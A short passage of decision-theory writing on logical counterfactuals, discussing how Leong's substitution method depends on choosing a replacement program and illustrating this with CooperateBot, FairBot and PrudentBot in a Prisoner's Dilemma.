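Leong's method removes the contradiction, but to use it we still need to know which parts of the world depend on f, since that is where f′ replaces f. He also leaves open how closely f′ must resemble f, and the choice of f′ can change the predicted payoff. Suppose f is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and defects against PrudentBot, and we want to know what would happen if it cooperated. CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, so either could serve as f′. But PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which gets 0, and cooperates with FairBot, which gets 2.
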